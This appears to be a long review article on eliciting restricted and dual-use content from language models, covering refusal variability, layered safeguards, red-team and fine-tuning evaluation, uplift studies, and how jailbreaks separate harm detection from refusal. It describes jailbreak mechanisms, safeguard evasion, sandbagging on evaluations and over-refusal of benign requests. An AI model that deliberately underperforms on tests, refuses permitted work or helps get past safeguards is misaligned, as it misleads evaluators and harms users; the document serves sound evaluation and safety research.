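# Eliciting Restricted and Dual-Use Content from Language Models by Prompting, and the Limits of the Method

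## What a prompt does and what models are trained to withhold

Eliciting restricted content from a language model means wording a request so that the model produces material its developer's policy bars it from giving to general users. Companies, government institutes and academic researchers do this, some to test whether a model's safeguards work and others to estimate what the model could help a malicious user do. The practice works because a model's response on a sensitive subject depends heavily on how the request is worded, who the asker claims to be and what form of answer they ask for. Evaluators agree on this, but they disagree about what such an answer or a refusal proves.

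### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text called tokens, which are words or parts of words. It starts from a prompt, x: all the text in front of the model before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) as well as whatever the user typed. From x the network computes a probability for every token that could come first. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next. The probability of a whole answer y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the steps:

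p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on x, so changing one word of the prompt can change all of them. Most changes of wording have little effect, but some shift a lot of probability from replies that open with an apology to replies that open with the requested content. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the first few words of a reply often determine the rest.

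Many different answers count as refusals, so a prompt's refusal probability, r(x), is the sum of p(y | x) over every answer y that withholds the substance. It might be 0.999 or 0.6. If it is 0.95, a tester who asks once will probably record a refusal, but one who asks twenty times, independently, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of seeing at least one answer that is not a refusal.

A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. If the network gives token i the raw score zᵢ, the software draws it with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). At T = 1 the software uses the network's own probabilities, a lower T makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely, and T = 0 by convention means always taking the top token.

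Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this matters for refusals. Larsen sent 876 plainly harmful requests from two public test sets to four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), five times at each of four temperatures. Another model then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied across the twenty tries for 18% to 28% of the requests. It varied across the five tries at temperature 1 for 13% to 24%, and even across the five at temperature 0 for 5% to 12%. In 454 pairings of a request with a model, 13% of the total, at least one try produced full compliance. The median pairing among those had an expected two tries to full compliance.

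Some of the variation at temperature 0 comes from rounding in the parallel arithmetic of graphics chips, and some from the labelling, since the judge occasionally gave identical texts different labels. When Larsen kept only the responses on which two judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. For 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, no single label appeared in at least sixteen of twenty tries, whereas all 15 self-harm requests met that threshold. Responses seem to vary most when it is unclear whether the request is harmful. These percentages come from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters running without a system prompt, and there is no good reason to apply them to a large commercial product, though such products also sample their answers.

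### Restricted and dual-use content

The developer decides what counts as restricted. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a document that defines how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI says the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully.

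Restricted content in the broad sense is anything the model must withhold from general users under such a policy. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises OpenAI's categories as a very small class of prohibited content and a larger restricted class, which includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data. The model may still translate or otherwise transform restricted material that the user supplies, even if it would not be allowed to produce that material itself.

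Dual-use content is knowledge or help that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, an administrator deciding whether to install an update and an intruder choosing a target would both ask, "Does this version of our web server software have any publicly known security flaws?" If they send the same prompt x, the model receives nothing that distinguishes them. Since p(y | x) is then the same for both, the model cannot treat them differently, however good its training.

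A policy for such questions has to go by who usually asks and whether attackers or defenders gain more from the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example (a system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model). Anthropic lets its general-access model look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders normally have. It blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers more often work that way, though it acknowledges that this also blocks some people with innocent reasons. Those refusals are not over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the policy permits, because the policy prohibits the search whatever the user's reasons.

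### The layers that withhold content

A user who gets no answer may have run into any of several measures, and they work quite differently.

The earliest safeguard a developer can use is to leave material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of that model's relative weakness in offensive cybersecurity and biology to Anthropic having avoided the relevant training. Rewording a prompt cannot recover what a model never learned, although a capable model may reconstruct some of it from related knowledge.

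After the network has learned from text, the developer gives it safety training, which uses feedback from people or other models to reward it for declining harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Safety training changes the network's parameters so that r(x) rises for harmful requests, but it rises unevenly because no set of training examples covers every way of asking.

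The system prompt adds text to x without changing the parameters. It has authority because developers train models to rank instructions by source. In OpenAI's scheme, the company's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. Anthropic measured the system prompt's effect on Fable 5.1 with harmful requests in seven languages and sixteen policy areas. Through the programming interface with no system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless. On the consumer site, with a near-final version of its system prompt, 99.53% were harmless, which reduced failures from about one in nineteen to one in two hundred. Refusals of benign requests rose from none to 0.34%. The grading was strict, and in many of the failures the model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, often while discouraging the activity. Anthropic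 had reported an effect in the same direction for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

Classifiers are separate models that read the prompt, the answer or both, and block what they classify as breaking the policy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* calls such monitors standard for frontier models, but notes that the ones that read text add delay and computation. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it runs, needs less computation. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe and runs a full classifier only on what the probe flags. On most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may get a good reply that doesn't show what Fable 5.1 would have written.

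*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) shows why these outcomes should be counted separately. Jev is a filter that scores each prompt for harmfulness. It blocks prompts that score above an upper threshold, and for those in the middle range it lets the model respond and then checks the response. A request can therefore be blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, or answered. In one configuration, Jev stopped 517 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before they reached the model. It also stopped 181 unsafe prompts and 24 safe ones from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them. A tester looking only at the final output would count all of these as refusals, but they are not evidence about the model's own training. The count of refusals by the model also needed correcting, because software that searched for tell-tale phrases had counted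 one harmless answer, to a question about pineapples joining political parties, as a refusal.

The last layer controls which accounts can use which model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to everyone but gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to individuals and organisations it has vetted. The two models have identical parameters, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and will soon have them in cybersecurity. This layer has the best chance of distinguishing the administrator from the intruder when they send the same prompt, because it uses information outside the prompt.

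### Knowing, saying and letting through

A sensitive request can test whether the model knows something, whether it will say it, and whether the whole system lets the answer through. "Knowing" is shorthand here for being able to produce correct information under some prompt or other. The three combine roughly as follows:

P(a correct answer reaches the user) = a · s · k · b

Here a is the chance that the input filter admits the request, s the chance that the model then attempts a substantive answer, k the chance that an attempt is correct, and b the chance that the output filter passes a correct answer. An evaluator who sees only the product of these four chances cannot work out the individual values. A delivery rate of 1% fits a model that knows nearly everything but nearly always refuses equally as well as one that always tries but is nearly always wrong. Theft of the model's parameters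 would matter much more in the first case, so the developer should guard against it there.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured two of the factors separately in models from 2024. They began with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that touch on knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that the models almost never refused them, so the scores approximate k. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The team then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that a would-be weapon maker might send, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models complied with 10–15%.

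So o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge but differed severalfold in how often they answered the requests. This contrast is more useful than the exact figures, which are imprecise. With 39 requests, 10–15% is four to six answers. A multiple-choice quiz also tests recognition, which is easier than writing out a correct procedure unaided. Because the team could reach only the released versions of the models, a refusal in the second test might have come from the model or from a filter in front of it.

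### Testing before and after safeguards

The direct way to measure k is to remove the refusals by using a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions but has not trained to refuse. Bowen and colleagues call a model without safety measures "pre-mitigation" and the safeguarded version "post-mitigation". They point out that if a developer trains for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, no pre-mitigation version exists, and the developer must build a helpful-only one specially for testing.

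Testing a model "without safeguards" can mean different things. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran the finished Mythos 5.1 with the classifiers off but the safety training still in place. On a test built from already patched flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic published no such results for Fable 5.1, which has the same parameters, but the classifiers fire so consistently on these tasks that its score would be close to that of Opus 4.8. For biology, refusals would have lowered the scores even with the classifiers off, so the expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a system for dangerous help, generally used an earlier helpful-only version.

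The helpful-only version still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. It also suspected that some of the faults its experts noticed, such as overconfident plans and guessed figures, might be worse in this version than in the finished model. Removing refusals can evidently change other behavior, so a helpful-only score is an estimate of what the released model knows. Older reports left even more room for doubt. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without saying how often they refused, and that models Meta described as running without guardrails still refused.

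*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report both kinds of test, because either one alone can be falsely reassuring. A model that passes the knowledge test because it knows little may have weak safeguards, which nobody will notice until a more capable successor inherits them. A model that passes the compliance test because it refuses reliably may still know a great deal, and anyone who bypasses the safeguards or steals the parameters can get at that knowledge. To show how the results combine, the team set thresholds of 60% accuracy on the chemistry quiz and 20% compliance with the dangerous requests, and GPT-4o exceeded both. They call these thresholds arbitrary, and whether GPT-4o passes depends on where they are set.

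One objection is that a company needs to show only that a model cannot do the dangerous thing or that it dependably refuses, not both. Bowen and colleagues reply that test results should also guide planning for later models and for safeguard failures. This reply is stronger against relying on refusals, since someone may find a way past them soon after release. Proof that today's model lacks the ability would be reason enough to release it, if anyone could prove it. But both tests give only lower bounds, because better prompts or tools might have brought out more ability from the unsafeguarded model, and a cleverer attack might have got more out of the safeguarded one.

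An evaluator usually has much less evidence than a pair of matched tests would provide. A public product returns a single text sampled from a distribution, after an unknown number of filters have acted on it. What can the evaluator infer if that text is an answer, or if it is a refusal?

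## Three views of what a prompted answer shows

Suppose a company asks ten people to get instructions for a dangerous procedure out of its new model, and after four weeks the model has refused every request. Some evaluators would take this as good evidence that the model is fit for release, because the people they worry about are no better at prompting than the ten testers. Others would point out that the testers tried a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and that the model may well be able to write the instructions. Still others would ask whether the instructions would have let a reader do anything they could not already do with a library and a search engine.

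This report calls the three views the sufficiency view, the floor view and the uplift view. Many organisations rely on more than one, because each suits a different decision.

### Prompting as a sufficient test

The sufficiency view starts from the way companies sell their most capable models. The parameters stay on the company's servers, and most customers can only send prompts and read what comes back. The argument then runs as follows:

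1. Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model can act on it only through prompts.
2. The red team that tests the system is at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as the likely misusers.
3. The system that the red team attacks is no harder to attack than the one customers will use.
4. So for the same effort, misusers will get no more out of the model than the red team did.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defends it by arguing that a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and that each contractor is probably more skilled. Judging the test then mostly means comparing the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'.

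*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a hypothetical developer worried about misuse by novices would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and novices here are people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer hires red-teamers who have a record of evading safeguards and no competing interest, such as shares in the company, and pays them large sums for succeeding. It gives them at least as much information about the system as a novice could have. It does not train the safeguards on the red team's own prompts, except through the routine patching that will continue after release, because further training on those prompts would make the safeguards look stronger than they are against anyone else.

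Each red team member works through a fixed set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many they have fulfilled against the time they have spent evading safeguards. Responses score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Time matters because a safeguard that takes two months to evade may still deter someone who would give up after two weeks. Clymer and colleagues don't let the system ban the red team's accounts, since that would leave the team less time to find weaknesses. The developer tells members when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

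That comparison of skill is between individuals, though, and a released model has far more users than the red team has members. Many users look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce restricted content its safeguards should have withheld) out of curiosity, and some publish what they find. If each of twenty red-teamers has a 4% chance of finding a jailbreak that works on almost any request, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. If each of 10,000 users has only a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. A novice can copy a published jailbreak without any of the skill needed to find it.

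Clymer and colleagues accept this and have the developer keep red-teaming after release. The team may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them wherever a novice could. If the estimated risk is on course to cross the agreed threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example parameters, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days. Redwood Research similarly divides a deployment into periods in which the model and its surroundings stay roughly the same and tests again in each, since the bound a red team provides holds only for a limited time.

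Developers of hosted models use this kind of reasoning to decide whether their safeguards are good enough for release. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI cites jailbreak testing by its own staff and by outsiders. It also reran jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and attacked the model with its latest automated red-teaming systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute sets out a similar procedure in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which threat actors they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence such as red-teaming results, plan regular reassessments, and then judge whether all this is sufficient.

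### Bounding people and bounding the model

A better red team gives a better estimate of what people can get out of a model, but it may not help if the model performs worse in tests than in use. For example, a model might write careless code whenever a task looks like a test, and good code when a customer brings it ordinary work. An evaluator with the best prompters could still underestimate that model if all their prompts looked like tests.

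Redwood Research therefore distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, the general name for procedures meant to bring out a model's best performance on a task. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on the dangerous performance that a human adversary could reach by interacting with the model or modifying it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do because inputs in real use unlock behaviour that the test inputs did not. In the first, a red team stands in for the misusers, and in the second, a deliberately pessimistic version of the model stands in for the model whose behaviour the developer can't trust. Each substitute must be at least as dangerous as what it replaces.

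Redwood Research counts a procedure as elicitation only if it yields such an upper limit. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, in which people call an attempt elicitation even if it fails. It requires the developer to argue that the procedure worked.

For the sufficiency view, the usual procedure is to prompt a helpful-only model, and Redwood Research breaks the case for it into three claims.

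The developer first claims to have listed the ways the model might underperform. One is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Another is harm aversion, in which the model remains reluctant to carry out dangerous tasks even though the developer trained it only to be helpful. A third is imitation of people. A model asked to fool a detector that reads its internal activity might write what a person would write in reply, instead of working out how to fool the detector.

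The next claim is that helpful-only training removes most of these behaviours. This depends on whether a behaviour is "unconcentrated", meaning that a model likely to show it in the evaluation is also likely to show it during helpful-only training, which can then correct it. Harm aversion is probably unconcentrated, because if the developer includes some dangerous tasks in the training, the reluctance will appear there and the training will reduce it.

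The developer claims that what remains is unlikely to occur. The main worry is that a model sandbags only on a few strategically important tasks, which might never come up in training. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence against this: the model can't think of sandbagging strategies, its scores continue the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as usual. Sandbagging would also be hard to hide, because a dip in scores on only a few tasks would be conspicuous, and underperforming on many tasks would expose the behaviour to every engineer trying to improve the model. It would be easier to hide for unfamiliar abilities. For example, nobody knows how good a model should be at manipulating its own internal activity, so nobody would notice a low score.

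Each claim can fail separately, and no one can be sure that a list of possible failures is complete. Training can't remove reluctance on subjects it leaves out, and a helpful-only model at Anthropic still declined some biology tasks, which suggests that some reluctance can survive. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were incapable of targeted sandbagging, and described them as barely on the edge of the deceptive reasoning it requires. A developer has to make that judgement again for each more capable model.

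If the three claims hold, the approach is convenient because one helpful-only model can be used for many different tests. Anthropic used the approach in July 2026 to assess whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability this required, and the finished model refused to take part.

Capability estimates help a developer decide how strong its safeguards need to be, which is a somewhat different decision from the one that safeguard tests inform. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It then fitted a set of safeguards to each model's abilities. If a test underestimated what a model can do, the developer might choose safeguards that are too weak, and red-teaming them against the wrong list of dangers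 might not reveal the mistake.

### Prompting as a floor

One correct answer proves that a model can produce it, whereas a thousand failures prove only that a thousand attempts failed. The floor view rests on this asymmetry. Let q(x) be the quality of the best answer that a model gives to prompt x, let S be the set of prompts that evaluators tried, and let X be the set of all possible prompts. Then

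max q(x) over S ≤ max q(x) over X

The evaluators measure the left-hand side. The test itself doesn't tell them how much larger the right-hand side is.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that an exhaustive search of prompts is impossible because there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, such strings, compared with a common estimate of about 10⁸⁰ particles. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, and evaluators look where they expect to succeed. The size of the space therefore means that no search can rule out a better prompt, but it doesn't show that one exists.

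People who hold the sufficiency view can accept all of this. A red team's best prompt may be far weaker than the best possible prompt and still be better than anything a lone misuser will find. The two sides disagree about whether the decision depends on what particular people will do or on what the model could do under any circumstances. For a hosted model that the company can withdraw, it may be enough to consider what particular people will do. A company that publishes a model's parameters can't withdraw them, so it must consider everyone who will ever download them and every technique anyone later invents.

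Another argument for the floor view would hold even if evaluators could try every prompt. A model's parameters may support an ability that the model hides or simply fails to show in response to text. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards, changes the parameters and may bring the ability out. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning on correct demonstrations the most widely adopted approach and says that a few demonstrations are enough to recover a hidden ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applies the concern to release decisions. Developers increasingly deploy a model because tests show that it can't do something dangerous, but tests that only vary the prompt don't reveal abilities the model hides.

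Che and colleagues propose supplementing prompting with "model tampering", which means fine-tuning a model or directly changing its internal activity. Their reasoning comes from safety engineering, where builders design a structure to bear several times its expected load. When anyone can download a model's parameters, tampering is a realistic attack, and an evaluation that leaves it out misses an obvious threat. They note that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming its open-weight Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did not mention tampering. Tampering tests also make sense for a leaked model, or for one that customers can fine-tune through the company's own service.

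The reasoning is less direct for an ordinary hosted model, because customers can't tamper with it and tampering is only a proxy for undiscovered prompts. This assumes that when tampering gets little out of a model, new prompts will too. Che and colleagues treat that assumption as a question for experiment, and their experiments all use models derived from one small open-weight model. They describe the resulting estimates as "conservative". *Reference-Grafting* calls them upper bounds, which is too strong if taken literally. A fine-tuning run is also a finite search, and other examples or more training might have brought out more.

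Redwood Research sets out what an evaluator must assume to draw any conclusion from a fine-tuning run that finds nothing. The evaluator trains the model on one set of tasks and measures it on another. If the model would underperform on the measured tasks, it must also underperform on the training tasks, or the training has nothing to correct. The training must also penalise underperformance and remove it. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. If the model underperforms only when asked to collude with other models, and the collusion task is in the test half, the training has no underperformance to correct. The demonstrations used in training may also be a problem, because people write most of them, and a model that works best in a way no person would think of may do worse by imitating them.

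Fine-tuning can also overstate a model's abilities. If the developer trains a model on the dangerous task itself, the model may learn something it could not do before, and a high score is then weak evidence about the version that customers will get. Making the training tasks less like the test tasks reduces this risk, but it also makes it more likely that the model will underperform only on the test.

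Regulators have taken up parts of both arguments. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the European Union's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers of frontier models to test and secure them. Signatories agree to minimise under-elicitation and deception such as sandbagging, problems central to the floor view, for instance by fine-tuning and prompt engineering. They also agree to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, which is the sufficiency view's standard. Their evaluation teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. The evaluations inform the decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable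 before it goes on sale in the EU.

Developers have arrived at a similar compromise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* reports that some of the industry body's member companies keep low-refusal versions of their models for testing and may fine-tune them for the capabilities of concern. It recommends putting in as much effort as realistic adversaries could manage, given their resources and alternatives, plus some room for techniques to improve after release. That amounts to measuring the floor and adding a margin. Nobody has a settled method for deciding how wide the margin should be.

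### Useful help as the measure

The uplift view objects to the quantity that both red-teaming and fine-tuning measure. Text does no harm until someone acts on it. That person has other sources of information, and may lack materials, equipment or practical skill that no answer can supply. What matters on this view is the difference the model makes:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

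The number of forbidden answers a red team elicits can overstate or understate uplift. The model may output a passage that its policy restricts but that any university library holds, which gives almost no uplift. It may also help a beginner through an ordinary laboratory technique without breaking any rule, and so remove the obstacle that had been stopping them.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways of getting closer to this quantity. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify the obstacles that currently prevent a particular harm, and evaluators test whether the model removes them. If novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, for instance, evaluators test whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, people attempt a safe imitation of a substantial part of the harmful process, some with the model and some with only conventional resources. The forum calls threat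 simulations the most direct widely available measure of risk, but they are slow and expensive. The organisers also supply the goal, the workspace and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. There is no agreed way to convert the difference in results between the two groups into a probability of disaster.

Clymer and colleagues connect uplift to red-teaming with a mathematical model. They define risk as the expected damage per year in each of three situations: no assistant exists, the assistant is available without safeguards, or it is available with them. In situation A,

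R(A) = a · D · ∫ p_A(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D the expected damage from a successful one, p_A(t) the probability that an attempt succeeds after t days of work, and f(t) the density of the time that people are willing to invest. The uplift from the safeguarded assistant is R(with safeguards) − R(no assistant). The whole equation thus measures harm to society, whereas a trial with volunteers would inform only p_A(t).

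The red team's curves enter through the time that safeguards cost. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests. The model then assumes

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

A novice who needs fifty answers and makes five requests a day would finish in ten days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds twenty days in total, the novice has the same chance of success on day thirty that they would otherwise have had on day ten, and someone who gives up after two weeks never gets there. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the answers save, the novice would be better off without the model.

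These equations assume that safeguards reduce risk only by slowing people down, and that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without that delay. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose conservative values. They call their work a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model suits harms that take weeks of assistance much better than harms that take only one or two answers. Its main use is to show that the same red-team curve could mean negligible or serious risk, depending on how many people would try and how long they would persist, which the red team's result leaves out.

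Government evaluators took an early interest in uplift. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, reported that the UK AI Security Institute planned human uplift evaluations alongside red-teaming and tests of AI agents. The institute frames its work on misuse around whether AI can "meaningfully assist" people in causing harm. Anthropic used uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several knowledge tests to decide on the protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It could not rule out the degree of uplift for which its policy requires stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, so it released the model with them. The rule required these safeguards if there was doubt, even without proof that the model would help anyone build a weapon.

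Uplift studies also have the problem that the floor view identifies. Volunteers use a model by prompting it, so if they prompt poorly, or if the model performs below its ability, the study will underestimate how much help the model could give.

### Where the views part

All three views must account for how much wording, roles and constraints change a response, because this determines how much a handful of prompts can reveal. They differ on five questions.

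1. Should a stated role or purpose change the answer? A red team will treat a claimed profession as more text that any misuser could type, so extra help given in response looks like a weakness. On the uplift view, one must also ask what a refusal costs real professionals and whether it would stop anyone else.

2. What does an attack success rate measure? This figure is the share of forbidden goals that a test judged to have been met. The sufficiency view needs it to reflect the effort a misuser would face. On the floor view it can only be a minimum, and on the uplift view it counts answers that may be useless.

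3. Do answers keep their quality when someone bypasses a refusal? If jailbreaks make answers worse, a red team that counts every answer as a success will overstate the help a misuser would get. An evaluator who uses the same answers to estimate ability will understate what the model can do.

4. Does a failure to elicit show that the ability is absent? Supporters of the sufficiency view will accept a failed attempt if they believe the three claims about helpful-only models. Supporters of the floor view want to see what fine-tuning brings out, and experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities bear on how far even that can be trusted.

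5. Does the elicited text help anyone do harm? The sufficiency view usually takes a complete and accurate answer as a warning in itself. On the uplift view the answer is only a reason to investigate, and trials with human participants have to settle whether it makes a difference.

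## How far wording, roles and constraints change the response

### Two explanations for uneven refusals

Users were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after its release. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why such prompts work, and later studies still start from them.

Wording can change a model's response partly because of competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that declining would mean disobeying an instruction or producing an implausible continuation. The response then depends on which aim the training reinforced more strongly for that kind of text. Also, once a reply has begun as an answer, it will probably continue as one.

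The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training carries over to fewer situations than the model's abilities do. The model learns its abilities from an enormous variety of text, while safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples. If a harmful request arrives in a language or format that the model can read but the safety examples did not cover, the model may answer as if it had never had safety training.

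Wei and colleagues tested these principles by writing prompts based on each one and trying them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Their best attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming. When they reversed the instructions that conflicted with refusing in one family of prompts, GPT-4 gave no restricted content at all, so the effect depended on what the instructions said and not just on the added text.

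These models are long out of date, and the scoring counted any on-topic reply as a success, whether or not it was accurate. But Wei and colleagues expected the problem to persist in newer models. Making a model larger doesn't remove a conflict between its objectives, and a more capable model can read more kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the network

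Neither explanation settles whether a model that answers a harmful request failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models by reading their internal activity.

For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded hidden states in three open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They looked at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token before the reply begins, which comes after some fixed formatting text. From averages over many requests they calculated two directions:

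harmfulness direction = mean state for harmful requests − mean state for harmless requests (at the end of the request)

refusal direction = mean state for refused requests − mean state for accepted requests (just before the reply)

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so measurements of harmfulness and refusal could have been capturing the same thing. The model's mistakes help distinguish them. At the end of the request, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Just before the reply, the states in these cases grouped by whether the model would refuse.

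Zhao and colleagues then added each direction to the hidden states of harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction. To tell the two directions apart, the team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". This suggests that the harmfulness direction does more than make refusals more likely, since that effect alone should have left the answer at "No".

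This gives a possible explanation for some over-refusal. A model may represent a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room as harmless, yet refuse it because of its phrasing. For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high, as one would expect if competing objectives had overridden the refusal. Some persuasive prompts lowered the harmfulness signal too. Used as a detector, that signal caught between 42% and 75% of the successful persuasive prompts, depending on the model. The rest registered as harmless, but the team had not tuned the detector's threshold, so some of the misses may be the detector's own errors.

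Several studies used other methods and also found that detecting harm is separate from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) located the detection of harm in the middle layers of a multilingual model and the change that produces a refusal in the late layers. The cosine similarity between the two directions never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Such a model could detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse unevenly across them. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a score read from layer 16 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.946, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 94.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet running or skipping a later layer could still change whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer, though the paper counts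 only six such cases. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers across five model families, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) calls them "partially distinct" in longer conversations.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) instead found the two directions to be similar. Where it could estimate both, their cosine similarity was 76% to 97% of the highest value the measurement allowed. The disagreement may come partly from what each team measured. Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, which could by itself make them look less alike, and the tool study could not estimate a refusal direction for most of its models because they refused so consistently in conversation. The question about harm is therefore better evidence of separation than any of the similarity measurements,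 because it showed that the directions have different effects. The tool study's behavioural results also fit a separation, since harmfulness could still be read from a model's hidden states when it handled a harmful request through a tool call, even where the refusal rate fell.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) swapped parts of the internal activity between 42 matched pairs of requests in one open model. The model's moral judgements changed more as more of the moral content was swapped, but the effect on refusal levelled off once the swap included a single harm signal. This suggests that refusal depends on a narrow part of what the network represents. A less direct check on four models found one exception, a Llama model whose refusals seemed to depend on broader moral content.

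*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes refusal as a gate that safety training adds while leaving the model's abilities largely unchanged. When the researchers removed the weights involved in writing harmful text, the model wrote such text poorly even after they bypassed its refusals. If safety training only adds a gate, rewording a prompt can change whether the model answers without changing what it is able to write.

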